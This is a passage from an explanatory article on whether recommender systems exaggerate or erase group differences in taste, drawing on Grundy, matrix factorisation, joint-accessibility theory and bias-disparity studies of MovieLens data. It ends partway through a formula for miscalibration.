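# Do personalised recommendations push people toward group stereotypes? Feedback loops, minority users and the evidence on filter bubbles

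## What does it mean to say that recommendations make people behave like a stereotype?

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks items for each user, using records of past behaviour. Netflix uses one to arrange films, Amazon to suggest products and YouTube to choose the next video. People mostly pick from what a service shows them, and the system then learns from what they picked. Critics have worried for years that this cycle changes the people who use these services.

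Some people fear that once a system has learned what women or teenagers usually watch, it will treat each of them as typical of their group, and that they will start to behave that way. Others fear nearly the opposite, that a service learning mostly from the majority will make everyone else less distinctive. People often add two other complaints to both fears, that recommendations narrow what a person sees and that they drive political camps apart. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others, and can even count against them.

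### A recommender that used stereotypes on purpose

"Stereotype" was once a technical term in this field. Elaine Rich's *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) described Grundy, an early recommender that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. Rich used "stereotype" to mean a cluster of characteristics that tend to go together in a kind of person, so that if you know someone is a judge, you can guess that she is over forty, well educated and fairly affluent.

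New users gave Grundy a name and a few words describing themselves. A name or a word could switch on one or more stereotypes. Each stereotype filled in part of the user's profile with predictions, many of them on a scale from −5 to +5, with a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The name John switched on the MAN stereotype, which predicted a taste for thrills, suspense and fast plots, a fairly high tolerance of violence and a negative interest in romance. In a profile that Rich prints for a woman who had called herself a feminist and an intellectual, the WOMAN stereotype supplied scores of +3 for romance and −5 for tolerance of violence.

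Rich watched 23 people use Grundy. They said they might like 102 of the 141 novels it chose using their profiles (72%), compared with 54 of the 114 it chose at random (47%). The profiles also included users' self-descriptions and corrections, so the difference does not show that guessing from gender helped. Grundy predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine confirmed it. The tenth was not interested, despite fitting three separate stereotypes that predicted the interest.

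Rich regarded a stereotype as a first guess that her program, Grundy, should discard once it had better evidence. Grundy also revised the stereotypes themselves. The scores for suspense and fast plots in the MAN stereotype fell considerably, because the men who used the program were mostly intellectuals who also liked philosophical novels and classics. But Rich noticed that early guesses counted for more than later ones, because they influenced which questions and suggestions came next.

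### How later systems learn, and how the loop closes

Most later recommenders have no handwritten stereotypes. Many use collaborative filtering, which recommends to a user what people with similar histories liked. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the two main types of collaborative filtering.

A nearest-neighbour method works directly from the histories. Say Joe liked three films. The system finds other users who liked the same three and counts what else they liked. If all of them liked *Saving Private Ryan* and two liked *Dune*, it recommends *Saving Private Ryan* first and *Dune* second. The method can also compare films instead of users. Two films are neighbours if the same users tend to give them similar ratings, and the system estimates Joe's rating of a new film from his ratings of its neighbours.

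Matrix factorisation takes a detour through numbers. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every film. Nearly all of it is blank. The data that Netflix released for the contest held more than 100 million ratings, but with about 500,000 customers and 17,000 films that fills little more than 1% of the cells. To estimate the rest, the method gives each user $u$ a list of numbers (a vector) $p_u$ and each film $i$ a vector $q_i$, often 20 to 100 numbers long. The estimated rating is then

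$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{T} p_u$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating over all films, $b_i$ is how far this film usually sits above or below that average, and $b_u$ is how generous this user is. The last term is the match between the two: multiply the vectors number by number and add up. Koren and colleagues take Joe and *Titanic*. The average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than most films and Joe gives 0.3 less than most people, which makes 3.9. If Joe's vector were (1, −0.5) and the film's (0.4, 0.6), the match would add 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the estimate would be 4.0.

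Nobody specifies what the numbers stand for. The system adjusts them until its estimates come close to the ratings it already has, with a penalty on large values so that a handful of ratings cannot produce an extreme vector. As a result, a user with little history gets estimates close to everybody's average. When Koren and colleagues looked at the vectors for Netflix films, the most important dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror for a male or adolescent audience to more serious films with strong female leads. Rich had typed something similar into Grundy by hand, but the Netflix system derived it from the ratings.

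Both methods depend on what people did earlier, which depends partly on what a system showed them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, divide this feedback loop into three stages: the system collects data from users, learns a model from the data, and serves the model's recommendations back to users, whose reactions become the next batch of data. The loop makes the records hard to interpret as evidence of taste. If someone has never watched a western, the log looks the same whether they dislike westerns or the service never offered one. Stinson (2021), in *Algorithms are not neutral*, points out that the system cannot learn from the ratings users would have given to things they never saw.

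### Outcomes that people run together

An invented film service has 1,000 users, who all watch the same number of films. 800 are men, who choose action 80% of the time and romance 20%. The other 200 are women, who on average choose action 30% of the time and romance 70%. One of the women likes the two genres equally and splits her viewing evenly between them.

If the system treats her as a typical woman, 70% of her list will be romance. This is exaggeration of group differences: members of a group see, or choose, more of what is typical of their group than they did before. If the system treats her as a typical user of the service, 70% of her list will be action, because that is the share across all 1,000 people. This is assimilation to the majority: members of a smaller group see, or choose, more of what the larger group likes. Both lists get her wrong by the same amount, in opposite directions.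 They can also hide each other. Suppose two women share her tastes, and one gets the romance-heavy list while the other gets the action-heavy one. Their average is a perfect half and half, and a study that reported only the average would find nothing amiss. (How best to measure either effect across a whole group is a separate problem.)

Narrowing means that a single user's consumption becomes less varied. Both of the skewed lists are narrower than the woman's own taste, so variety alone is not enough to tell which way the system pushed her. Assimilation can even increase variety, as it would if the system started adding the majority's action films to the list of a woman who watched only romances.

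Narrowing also differs from homogenisation, in which different users' consumption becomes more alike. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) presents a model in which recommendations lead users to converge on the same parts of the catalogue, even though they can widen the range of what each user consumes. For example, a fan of westerns and a fan of musicals might both start watching the same ten hits, which would broaden each person's viewing while making the two more alike.

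Political polarisation means that political camps move further apart in their opinions or in how they feel about each other, rather than in what they consume. A common measure is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least twelve definitions of polarisation in the literature.

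Much of the confusion between narrowing and polarisation goes back to two books. In *Republic.com*, Cass Sunstein (2001) asked what would happen to democracy once everybody could have what Nicholas Negroponte of MIT had called a "Daily Me", a package of news and entertainment containing only what that person wanted. Sunstein mostly had in mind filtering that people do for themselves, by choosing topics from a menu or joining a discussion group of like-minded people. His essay *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) describes the danger of such groups as group polarisation, in which people who talk among themselves tend to move to a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. Sunstein gives two explanations. Members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for one side, and they adjust their views to look good to one another. The effect is stronger where people think of themselves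 as a group with a shared identity. In this tradition, an echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whatever the cause.

The activist Eli Pariser shifted the blame to the software. In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he traces the idea to Google's announcement that it would personalise search for everyone. He and a friend tried the same search and got almost entirely different results, though this is only an anecdote. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book that made the term famous, defines the filter bubble as the "unique universe of information" that prediction engines create for each person. Pariser considers it new because people are alone in it, cannot see it and did not choose to enter it. As a working definition, a filter bubble is a narrowed or one-sided range of content that results from algorithmic personalisation,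 though researchers disagree over how narrow the range has to be.

In Sunstein's account, people gather in groups and make each other more extreme, while in Pariser's each person is alone. Neither account quite describes recommendations turning people into stereotypes. A system that showed each user a truly unique selection would not be stereotyping anyone. But Pariser also describes the filters as extrapolating from "the things people like you like", and a system that does this coarsely enough will show the same selection to everyone it counts as similar.

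Some later writers distinguish filter bubbles from echo chambers. Wang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, use "filter bubble" for individuals and "echo chamber" for groups, and Pappalardo and colleagues do roughly the same. Others treat the two as parts of one causal chain, although each link is a separate empirical claim. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating recommenders, describes filter bubbles as the result of showing users content similar to their history, "resulting in" isolation, polarisation and echo chambers.

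### Two kinds of minority

Women on the invented service are a demographic minority, meaning a smaller group defined by a trait such as gender, age, ethnicity or country. People who prefer romance are a taste minority, meaning a smaller group defined by preference. The two groups only partly overlap, because some men prefer romance and some women prefer action.

Stinson's example of a taste minority is a reader who has liked only medieval Persian editions of ancient medical texts. This reader may still be recommended *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, because whatever a person likes, someone else who liked it has probably bought that book too. Stinson also argues that people at the margins of a distribution of preferences tend to be socially marginalised. This is plausible for some tastes, but it needs to be shown case by case. Ekstrand and colleagues, whom Stinson cites, found that recommenders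 served users of different genders and ages unequally well, but the larger group was not always served better.

Members of a demographic minority can also experience both kinds of error. Stinson mentions Jewish users who complain that a service recommends Christmas films to them, which looks like assimilation. Stinson also mentions a viewer who watches one episode of *RuPaul's Drag Race* and then gets recommended every coming-of-age story about a gay teenager, which looks like exaggeration. These examples do not show how often either error happens.

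### Where a change can occur

A claim that recommendations have made someone more stereotypical could refer to a change in any of four places:

1. the list the system shows;
2. the profile the system stores;
3. what the person does;
4. what the person wants, or believes about themselves.

Researchers can use test accounts to collect lists of recommendations. Companies usually keep their profiles of users internal, so outsiders have to infer them. Logs record what people click and watch, but researchers generally have to ask people what they want or believe.

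Evidence about one of these places does not establish anything about the next. A list full of romances might come from a profile that labels the woman a romance fan, or from a promotion that every user sees that week. A profile can also be wrong without changing the person. One of Grundy's users, John Greene, had described himself as Jewish, so the program inferred that he was interested in religious questions and offered him a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. He turned it down, and after a few questions Grundy corrected the profile.

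Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want because it depends on what they are offered. If 70% of the films on offer are romances and the woman picks at random, about 70% of what she watches will be romance, even though her tastes haven't changed. Her viewing history now resembles that of a typical woman on the service, and the next round of training will use it.

Recommendations can also change what people watch without detectably changing their opinions. In an experiment that Pappalardo and colleagues summarise, Liu and colleagues put 7,851 people on a video site resembling YouTube and gave them either balanced or slanted recommendations about gun control and the minimum wage. The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how much they used the site, but had no significant effect on their political attitudes. The experiment cannot rule out a slow effect over years of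 use.

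## How can a system that is never told a user's group still treat the user as typical of it?

Suppose the invented film service keeps no record of gender, and a new user's first film is a romance. To keep the sums simple, assume that each of the 200 women picks romance 70% of the time and each of the 800 men 20% of the time, independently from film to film. Among everyone whose first film was a romance, the share whose second film is also a romance is

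$$\frac{0.2\times 0.7^2+0.8\times 0.2^2}{0.2\times 0.7+0.8\times 0.2}=\frac{0.13}{0.30}\approx 43\%,$$

against 30% for the service as a whole. After three romances in a row, the figure for the fourth film is 66%, close to the women's average. The system can get all of this by counting histories. Anyone who wanted to guess the user's gender could do that too: the chance that the user is a woman rises from 20% before the first film to 47% after one romance and 91% after three.

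A user's behaviour can reveal their group even when nobody states it, and such behaviour is called a proxy for the group. Deleting the gender field from a database leaves these proxies in place. The Netflix model that Koren and colleagues examined identified films aimed at a male or adolescent audience from ratings alone. Chatbots may pick up similar cues from the way a person writes.

Some designers try to remove the proxies. *Alleviating User-Sensitive bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* (2025) describes training a classifier to recover the sensitive trait from the user's vector while the recommender learns vectors that defeat the classifier. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) warns that inferring interests from histories may expose sensitive preferences. Both are reasons to expect leakage, but neither is a measurement of it. Other designers add the group on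 purpose. A survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Interest Recommendation*, covers methods that use "social group information". Its example, that highly educated, well-off women may prefer perfume, fashion and cosmetics, resembles the stereotypes used in Grundy.

Proxies explain how the typical woman's tastes get into a new user's list, but not why they would stay there after a year of viewing that doesn't fit them. Rich expected better evidence to replace a stereotype, but there is a mathematical reason why it sometimes can't.

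### Dislikes travel too

Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* that collaborative filtering passes on dislikes as well as likes. If Alice and Bob both like one film and Alice hates a second, the system lowers its estimate of how much Bob will like the second. This is sensible for most people in Bob's position, but it goes wrong for someone who likes two things when most fans of each avoid the other.

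Guo and colleagues study matrix factorisation without the terms for averages, so the score of item $j$ is just the match (the inner product) between the user's vector $u$ and the item's vector $v_j$:

$$s(j)=u^{T}v_j .$$

The system recommends the $K$ items with the highest scores. With $n$ items and vectors of $d$ numbers, it satisfies joint accessibility if

$$\text{for every set } S \text{ of } K \text{ items there is a } u\in\mathbb{R}^d \text{ whose top } K \text{ is } S.$$

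This test allows any user vector, so if a set fails, no viewing history could lead the system to recommend exactly that set.

The idea extends *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019), which studied single items. The paper calls an item reachable if some allowed change to a user's ratings would get it recommended. When the system recommends only one item, the reachable items for some user vector are those at the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses all the item vectors. An item inside the shape always scores lower than one of the corner items. The paper audited models of 10,681 films, using about 10 million MovieLens ratings. With 16 numbers per vector, the audit could confirm only about 60% of the films as available to users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or more, it could confirm about 99%. The films it could not confirm tended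 to have fewer and lower ratings.

Guo and colleagues prove a similar condition for sets of items. A set $S$ of $K$ items is accessible if and only if the sum of its vectors, $\sum_{i\in S}v_i$, is a corner of the convex hull of the sums for all sets of $K$ items. This is because the top $K$ items are the set with the largest total score, $u^{T}\sum_{i\in S}v_i$.

For pairs there is an easier picture, provided that all the item vectors have length 1 and so lie on a sphere. Give each item the territory (its Voronoi cell) of points at least as close to it as to any other item:

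$$V_k=\{x \text{ on the sphere}: \operatorname{dist}(x,v_k)\le \operatorname{dist}(x,v_j)\text{ for all } j\}.$$

A pair is accessible if and only if the two items' territories share a border. If another item's territory lies between them, that item comes first.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for some item vectors, every item is accessible on its own but some set of $K$ items is not. So a service could truthfully report that every film in its catalogue can be recommended to somebody, even if some combinations of films can't be recommended together to any user.

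### Four films on a circle

If an action film sits at 0 degrees on a circle, a comedy at 90, a romance at 180 and a documentary at 270, their vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A user with vector $(x, y)$ gives them scores of $x$, $y$, $-x$ and $-y$. Each film can come first, for a user whose vector points at it. For the action film and the romance to be the top two, both $x$ and $-x$ would have to be greater than both $y$ and $-y$. But one of $x$ and $-x$ is always zero or less, and one of $y$ and $-y$ is always zero or more, so no user vector can produce that ranking.

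The other two conditions give the same result. The vectors of the action film and the romance add up to (0, 0), the middle of the square formed by the sums (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Each film's territory is a quarter of the circle, and the quarters around 0 and 180 degrees don't touch. A list of three films could include both for a user at 90 degrees, but the comedy would come first.

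Suppose a woman rates both the action film and the romance one star higher than the averages would suggest. To find the vector that best fits her ratings, the system minimises $(1-x)^2+(1+x)^2$, which gives $x=0$. The penalty on large values sets $y$ to 0 as well. The model has recorded none of her taste, and if it includes the averages, it will rank the films by how much everyone else likes them, which is assimilation to the majority. If she instead rates the romance one star above expectation and the action film half a star above, the best fit without the penalty is $x=-0.25$. The model then predicts that she will like the romance and dislike the action film, although she liked both. This is exaggeration if romance is typical of her group. The same geometric limit can therefore produce either error, depending on small differences in the ratings.

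With a third dimension, the system can rank any two of these four films above the others. The films' vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The user's vector is then the sum of the vectors of the two films that should rank highest. For the first two films, the sum is (2, 0, 0), which gives each of them a score of 2 and each of the others −2. The same method works for all six pairs.

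### How much depends on the number of dimensions

Three dimensions are too few to put every pair of films in a real catalogue within reach. On an ordinary sphere, $n$ items can have at most $3n-6$ pairs of neighbours. With five films, at least one of the ten pairs is therefore out of reach, and with 400 films, at most 1,194 of the 79,800 pairs are within reach.

With a fourth dimension, this obstacle disappears. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) uses a curve on which every item has the same length and an angle $\theta$ of its own:

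$$\gamma(\theta)=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta).$$

The films at angles $a$ and $b$ can be reached with a user vector that gives the film at each angle $\theta$ a score equal to a constant minus $(1-\cos(\theta-a))(1-\cos(\theta-b))$. That product is zero at $a$ and $b$ and positive everywhere else, so those two films score highest however many others there are. More generally, *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) sets out the classical result that $d$ dimensions can make every set of up to $d/2$ items (rounded down) reachable. Commercial models use far more than four dimensions, so geometry alone doesn't make any pair unreachable.

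However, the winning films may outscore the others by only a tiny margin. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that $2k+1$ dimensions are enough to separate every set of $k$ items from the rest. But for pairs from a catalogue of 10,000 items, its bound guarantees a margin of only about $4\times10^{-18}$, which ordinary rounding would erase. The best possible margin requires a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to $k\log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the number of items in the catalogue.

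In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum number of dimensions document search needs if the wanted documents must score at least 0.2 higher than the rest on a scale from −1 to 1. For 10,000 documents, the minimum is 8 dimensions to make every possible pair retrievable, 33 for every set of ten and 233 for every set of 100. Training needs more in practice. When they adjusted the vectors directly to make every pair retrievable, 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, although the theoretical minimum was 4. The training method explains part of this gap, since Bangachev and colleagues succeeded with far fewer dimensions by using a different objective.

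Keeping combinations reachable is harder in a recommender than in either experiment, because a recommender is trained only to fit ratings. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, note that a model with one dimension can produce only two rankings, the popularity ranking and its reverse. On three real datasets, their smallest models recommended items that were much more popular than those recommended by larger models.

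Large vectors give new users less control over their recommendations, though. Dean and colleagues found that users with short histories could steer recommendations to more of the catalogue with a small model than with a large one, and that larger models gave more control only to people who had rated many films.

### What the experiments tested

Guo and colleagues trained ordinary matrix factorisation models with 32 or 64 numbers per vector and looked at the top two recommendations from the 400 most popular items.

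Their first simulation had 69,878 users and 10,677 items. Each simulated user had two separate interests, drawn at random, and a user's true rating of an item was the higher of the two interests' scores. The trained model recommended each of the 400 items to somebody, but only 28,451 of the 79,800 possible pairs of items (35.7%). An oracle that knew the users' true tastes would have recommended 42,729 pairs (53.5%). The model recommended the most similar pairs more than ten times as often as the least similar, whereas the oracle recommended both about equally often.

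On the real MovieLens ratings, the model recommended only 6,433 pairs (8.1%), and it recommended the most similar pairs almost 100 times as often as the least similar. This result is harder to interpret because nobody knows MovieLens users' true tastes. People who like one war film often do like another, and some of the missing pairs may be ones nobody wanted.

For each pair of films, Guo and colleagues also searched for a user vector that would rank both at the top. They invented a user who liked only those two films, found the vector that best fitted this pattern, and checked whether the two films ranked highest. Most pairs of MovieLens films that the system recommended individually failed this test. The search is approximate, so a failure doesn't prove that no suitable vector exists. Solving the linear inequalities in their proof would show whether one does.

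In the first simulation, the search mostly succeeded once the vectors had 64 numbers. But even with 128 numbers, the variety of pairs that the simulated users received did not improve, although the predicted ratings became more accurate. Suitable vectors often existed, but training did not produce them for the users who needed them.

The "stereotyping" in the title comes mainly from a second simulation, with 20,000 users, 500 items and five topics. Guo and colleagues made one topic the opposite of the others on 20 of the 64 numbers used to represent it. A fifth of the users were a minority who liked that topic and one of the majority's topics equally. More than 99% of their top two recommendations came from the minority topic, compared with about 45% if the recommendations had matched their true tastes. No minority user received one item from each of the two topics they liked, although 30%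 of their pairs should have been mixed.

This exaggeration is severe, but Guo and colleagues designed the conditions for it. Their model left out each item's average rating, which is one way the majority's taste can influence a recommendation list. So the simulation can't show whether exaggeration or the pull toward the majority's taste would be stronger in a complete system.

None of these experiments tests a demographic group. The minority is a simulated group of users with minority tastes, and the MovieLens analysis uses no data on gender, age or ethnicity. Guo and colleagues infer the consequence for cultural minorities, on the condition that other users dislike the items specific to that culture. This condition isn't met when the majority has never heard of a film, because their ratings are then missing rather than low, and a model that ignores missing ratings doesn't treat them as dislike.

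Some evidence from real users suggests that mixed tastes are a disadvantage. In *Can One Embedding Fit All?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted users in four datasets by how varied their past choices were, and found that those with broader interests generally got less accurate recommendations. These users' vectors were also further from the items they had chosen, as expected if a single vector falls between several interests. But broad tastes are harder to predict with any method, and they aren't necessarily unusual combinations.

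### Giving each user several vectors

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is to give each user $m$ vectors and score each item by the best match among them:

$$s(j)=\max_{1\le i\le m}u_i^{T}v_j .$$

A low score from one vector no longer matters. On the circle, a user with the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives a score of 1 to the action film and the romance, and 0 to the other two films. By Theorem 3.2, if every item is accessible on its own and $m\ge K$, every set of $K$ items is jointly accessible. When all item vectors have length 1, we can prove this by using the vectors of the $K$ wanted items as the user's vectors. Each wanted item then scores 1, and every other item scores less.

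This guarantee requires ten vectors for a list of ten, and the theorem does not show whether training will find the right ones. In the simulations, Guo and colleagues compared single vectors with the oracle, not with a trained multi-vector model.

Companies already use models that give each user several vectors. Li and colleagues trace the idea's popularity to MIND, a 2019 system that handled much of the homepage traffic of the Chinese shopping app Tmall, and they list fairness among the topics that need more research. The weak point is training. *MIMA* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "interest collapse", in which a user's vectors become nearly identical. The vector that already fits best keeps getting the updates and drifts toward an average of the user's interests, while the others get little to learn from. On data from the location-sharing network Gowalla, the top 20 suggestions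 from ComiRec, an early multi-vector model, included 6.3% of the places that users went on to visit, compared with 8.8% for a single-vector model.

Mao and colleagues at Alibaba assign different vectors to different items that a user clicked in the same session. Their model also multiplies each vector's scores by how often the user acts on that interest, so an item that fits an occasional interest must be a much better match to be recommended. This weighting is reasonable for accuracy, but it works against occasional interests, which a single vector already tends to lose. *Mosaic* (2026), from Meta, gives users several specialised vectors and penalises overlap between them, though the guarantee in its Theorem 3.2 applies only where a system scores items by the best match.

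Single-vector retrieval is also still in use. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) reports a new deployment on Autodesk's website. In many services, however, it is only the first stage. *PAIR* (2026) describes how LinkedIn uses vector matching to select candidates and a separate model to rank them. Two dissimilar items are more likely to both make a long list of candidates than to be the top two, and the ranking model need not use an inner product. The limit therefore applies less strictly to what the user finally sees, but the ranking model can't restore an item that the first stage dropped.

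Models that process a user's history as a sequence update the user's vector as the person clicks, so someone might get action films on Friday and romances on Saturday. But each list can still come from a single vector, and *To Copy, or not to Copy* (2023) explains that a single vector can't always represent a taste with several separate peaks.

Generative recommenders drop the single match altogether. They write out a code for the next item, one symbol at a time, and similar items share the first symbols of their codes. On the video app Kwai in Brazil, this method supplied 57% of what users saw in a 2026 test that *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports. It has a limit of its own. Hou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation*, found that when two items' codes differed only in the last symbol, their probabilities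 rose and fell together across users, with a correlation of about 1. They prove that the chance of two random users receiving the items in opposite orders is at most

$$\frac{4\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\mu^2+2\sigma^2(1-\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, $\mu$ is the average difference between the items' probabilities and $\sigma$ is how much each probability varies between users. If $\mu$ equals $\sigma$, a correlation of 0.8 allows opposite orders up to 57% of the time, and a correlation of 0.98 only 8%. A user who prefers the less popular of two similar items will therefore usually see them in the majority's order. Hou and colleagues loosen the link by adding an extra symbol at the start of each code, so that the same item can be reached by several routes, and this improved ranking accuracy by an average of 3.45%.

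## Do recommendation lists exaggerate group differences or erase them?

Recommendation lists can exaggerate some group differences and erase others at the same time. In a widely used set of film ratings, a nearest-neighbour system recommended fewer romances to women than they had chosen for themselves, which moved them toward the men's taste. It cut the men's romances even more, so the two groups' lists were further apart than their own choices. The direction a group moves depends on its size and the strength of its preferences, and different algorithms can move the same people in opposite directions.

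Researchers measure this by comparing what a group chose with what a system then recommends to it. Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, start from the preference ratio, the share of a group's choices that falls in a given category. If the members of group $G$ made $n_G$ choices in all, and $n_{G,C}$ of these were in category $C$, the ratio is

$$PR_{\text{chosen}}=\frac{n_{G,C}}{n_G} .$$

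Counting the items recommended to the group instead gives $PR_{\text{recommended}}$. Bias disparity is the relative change from one to the other:

$$BD=\frac{PR_{\text{recommended}}}{PR_{\text{chosen}}}-1 .$$

Tsintzou and colleagues first divide each ratio by the category's share of the catalogue and call the result "bias". A bias above 1 means the group picks from the category more often than it would if it chose at random. The category's share cancels out in the bias disparity.

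On the invented film service, women choose romance 70% of the time. Suppose the service makes ten recommendations to each of the 200 women, and 1,100 of the 2,000 recommendations are romances. The ratio falls to 55%, and the bias disparity for romance is 0.55/0.70 − 1, or about −0.21. Action rises from 30% to 45%, a bias disparity of +0.50. Both values come from the same shift of 15 percentage points, and the action figure is larger only because it starts from a smaller base. Since action is what the men like, its positive value here is a sign of assimilation, not of lists that exaggerate what is typical of women.

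### How a 70% preference becomes a one-sided list

Tsintzou and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and 1,000 items, with two groups of users and two categories of items. Each group preferred a different category, and each user chose about 50 items. The recommender was UserKNN, a nearest-neighbour method. It scores an item by the share of a user's $K$ closest neighbours who chose it, giving more weight to those whose histories overlap most with the user's:

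$$V(u,i)=\frac{\sum_{n}\text{sim}(u,n)\,S(n,i)}{\sum_{n}\text{sim}(u,n)} .$$

Here $S(n,i)$ is 1 if neighbour $n$ chose item $i$ and 0 otherwise. The system then recommends the ten items with the highest scores.

With equal-sized groups and equal-sized categories, the system kept preference ratios of up to about 0.6 the same or lowered them. It raised higher ratios sharply, most of all at 0.8, where it recommended only items from each group's favourite category.

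The threshold arises because users with strong preferences have neighbours like themselves, while users with weak preferences have mixed neighbours. Suppose a user with a 70% preference picks about 35 of the 500 items in the favourite category and 15 of the 500 in the other. If all 50 of the user's neighbours belong to the same group, an average item in the favourite category has been picked by 3.5 of them, compared with 1.5 for the other category. The system fills the list's ten places with the items picked by the most neighbours, so nearly all of them come from the favourite category. If half the neighbours belong to the other group, the average is 2.5 in both categories, and the list comes out roughly even despite the user's preference.

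Two other results fit this account. Using more neighbours increased the exaggeration, as expected if chance differences between items then matter less. The final lists were also more one-sided than the pool of all items with a score above zero, so much of the exaggeration comes from the ranking.

Group size changes the result. When both groups had a preference ratio of 0.7, a group that made up 30% of users or less moved toward the larger group's taste. The lists exaggerated the preferences of groups that made up 35% to 50% of users, though less than those of the larger group. Small groups probably shift toward the majority because their members find many of their closest matches there by chance. The women on the invented service make up a fifth of its users and have an equally strong preference, so this simulation would predict assimilation for them.

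Recommendations can also pull a group with no strong preference toward another group's taste. When one of two equal groups chose evenly between the categories, its lists tilted toward what the other group liked. The other group's preference grew too, and by more than when the groups had opposite tastes, because no opposing preference offset it. Even a group of 5% with a clear preference could tilt the lists of the remaining 95%, who had none.

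Category size also mattered. With both groups' ratios still at 0.7, the lists exaggerated a preference for a category that made up half the catalogue or less. When the category made up 60% to 70% of the catalogue, a ratio of 0.7 was barely more than random choice would produce, and the lists shifted toward the smaller category, which the other group strongly favoured.

Tsintzou and colleagues also ran the system over five rounds. In each round, simulated users accepted about seven in ten recommendations, with a higher chance of accepting those with higher scores, and the accepted items were added to the data for the next round. A starting ratio of 0.6 hardly changed, while lower ratios fell and higher ones rose. The groups were equal in size, so these results don't show how repeated recommendations affect a small minority.

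### Women, men, action and romance

Tsintzou and colleagues took their real data from MovieLens 1M, which contains a million ratings by 6,040 people who joined a film recommendation site in 2000. They kept the 1,259 users, 981 men and 278 women, who had at least 90 ratings of action films and romances.

The women hardly preferred either genre. Their bias toward romance was 1.03 in their own choices but 0.85 in their recommendations, while their bias toward action rose from 0.97 to 1.14. The men's bias toward romance fell from 0.58 to 0.28. Because the two genres had nearly the same number of films, halving these figures gives the approximate shares. Romance fell from 51% of the women's choices to 42% of their recommendations, and from 29% to 14% for the men. The women's lists therefore moved toward the majority's taste, while the men's lists exaggerated the men's existing taste. The gap between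 the women's and men's romance shares grew from about 22 percentage points to 28.

In *Crank up the volume*, Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019) ran eight algorithms on a sample built the same way, with the same numbers of men and women. Action made up 72.1% of the men's choices and 50.2% of the women's. UserKNN, ItemKNN (which compares items instead of users) and a list of the most popular films all recommended more action to both groups than they had chosen. The size of the distortion, added up across both genres, was larger for women with ItemKNN (2.10 against 0.99 for men) but larger for men with UserKNN (1.09 against 0.75 for women).

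Two forms of matrix factorisation, BiasedMF and SVD++, instead brought both groups close to an even split of action films and romances. Lin and colleagues regard this as fairer to women because it reduces the number of unwanted action films. However, both algorithms predicted people's preferences very poorly. On nDCG, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, they scored 0.20 and 0.17, compared with 0.57 for UserKNN and 0.48 for recommending the most popular films to everyone. The catalogue had 468 action films and 436 romances, so lists drawn at random would also have been close to even. Both algorithms also gave mixed lists to ten men who had never chosen a romance. The even split may mean only that these two models had learned little about individual taste.

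A third form, WRMF, was much more accurate (0.51). It recommended slightly more romance to women and slightly more action to men than each group had chosen, so it exaggerated group differences a little.

Lin and colleagues attribute the pull toward action to the male majority. Men supply more of the neighbours in UserKNN and more of the ratings in ItemKNN, so their preferences dominate. But Tsintzou and colleagues repeated their test with a random sample of 278 men, equal to the number of women. The women's bias toward romance still fell, from 1.03 to 0.92, so the researchers concluded that the imbalance in numbers was not the cause.

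Group size probably explains part of the drop, but not all of it. With equally large groups, the drop was about 60% as large as the original one, although the smaller sample also gave the system less data to learn from. The remaining drop is consistent with the simulation in which a group with no strong preference took on the taste of an equally large group that had one. UserKNN's rule of recommending only films that a user hasn't rated may also contribute, because someone who has already rated dozens of romances has fewer good ones left.

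Lin and colleagues ran a second test with crime and science fiction, using 1,335 men and 259 women with similar tastes. Science fiction made up 70% of the men's choices and 67% of the women's. The nearest-neighbour methods exaggerated this preference in both groups, and no algorithm distorted the women's lists significantly more or less than the men's. Being outnumbered therefore has little effect on a group's recommendations when its tastes match the majority's.

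### Measuring individuals, and a misleading "stereotype" score

A group's average can hide errors in opposite directions, so some researchers compare each person's list with that person's own history. The mismatch is called miscalibration. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of this work, opens with an example from Harald Steck, who introduced the idea: a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list with roughly the same mix. If $p(c)$ is the share of genre $c$ in the user's history and $q(c)$ its share in the list, miscalibration is

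$$MC=\sum_{c}p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)} ,$$

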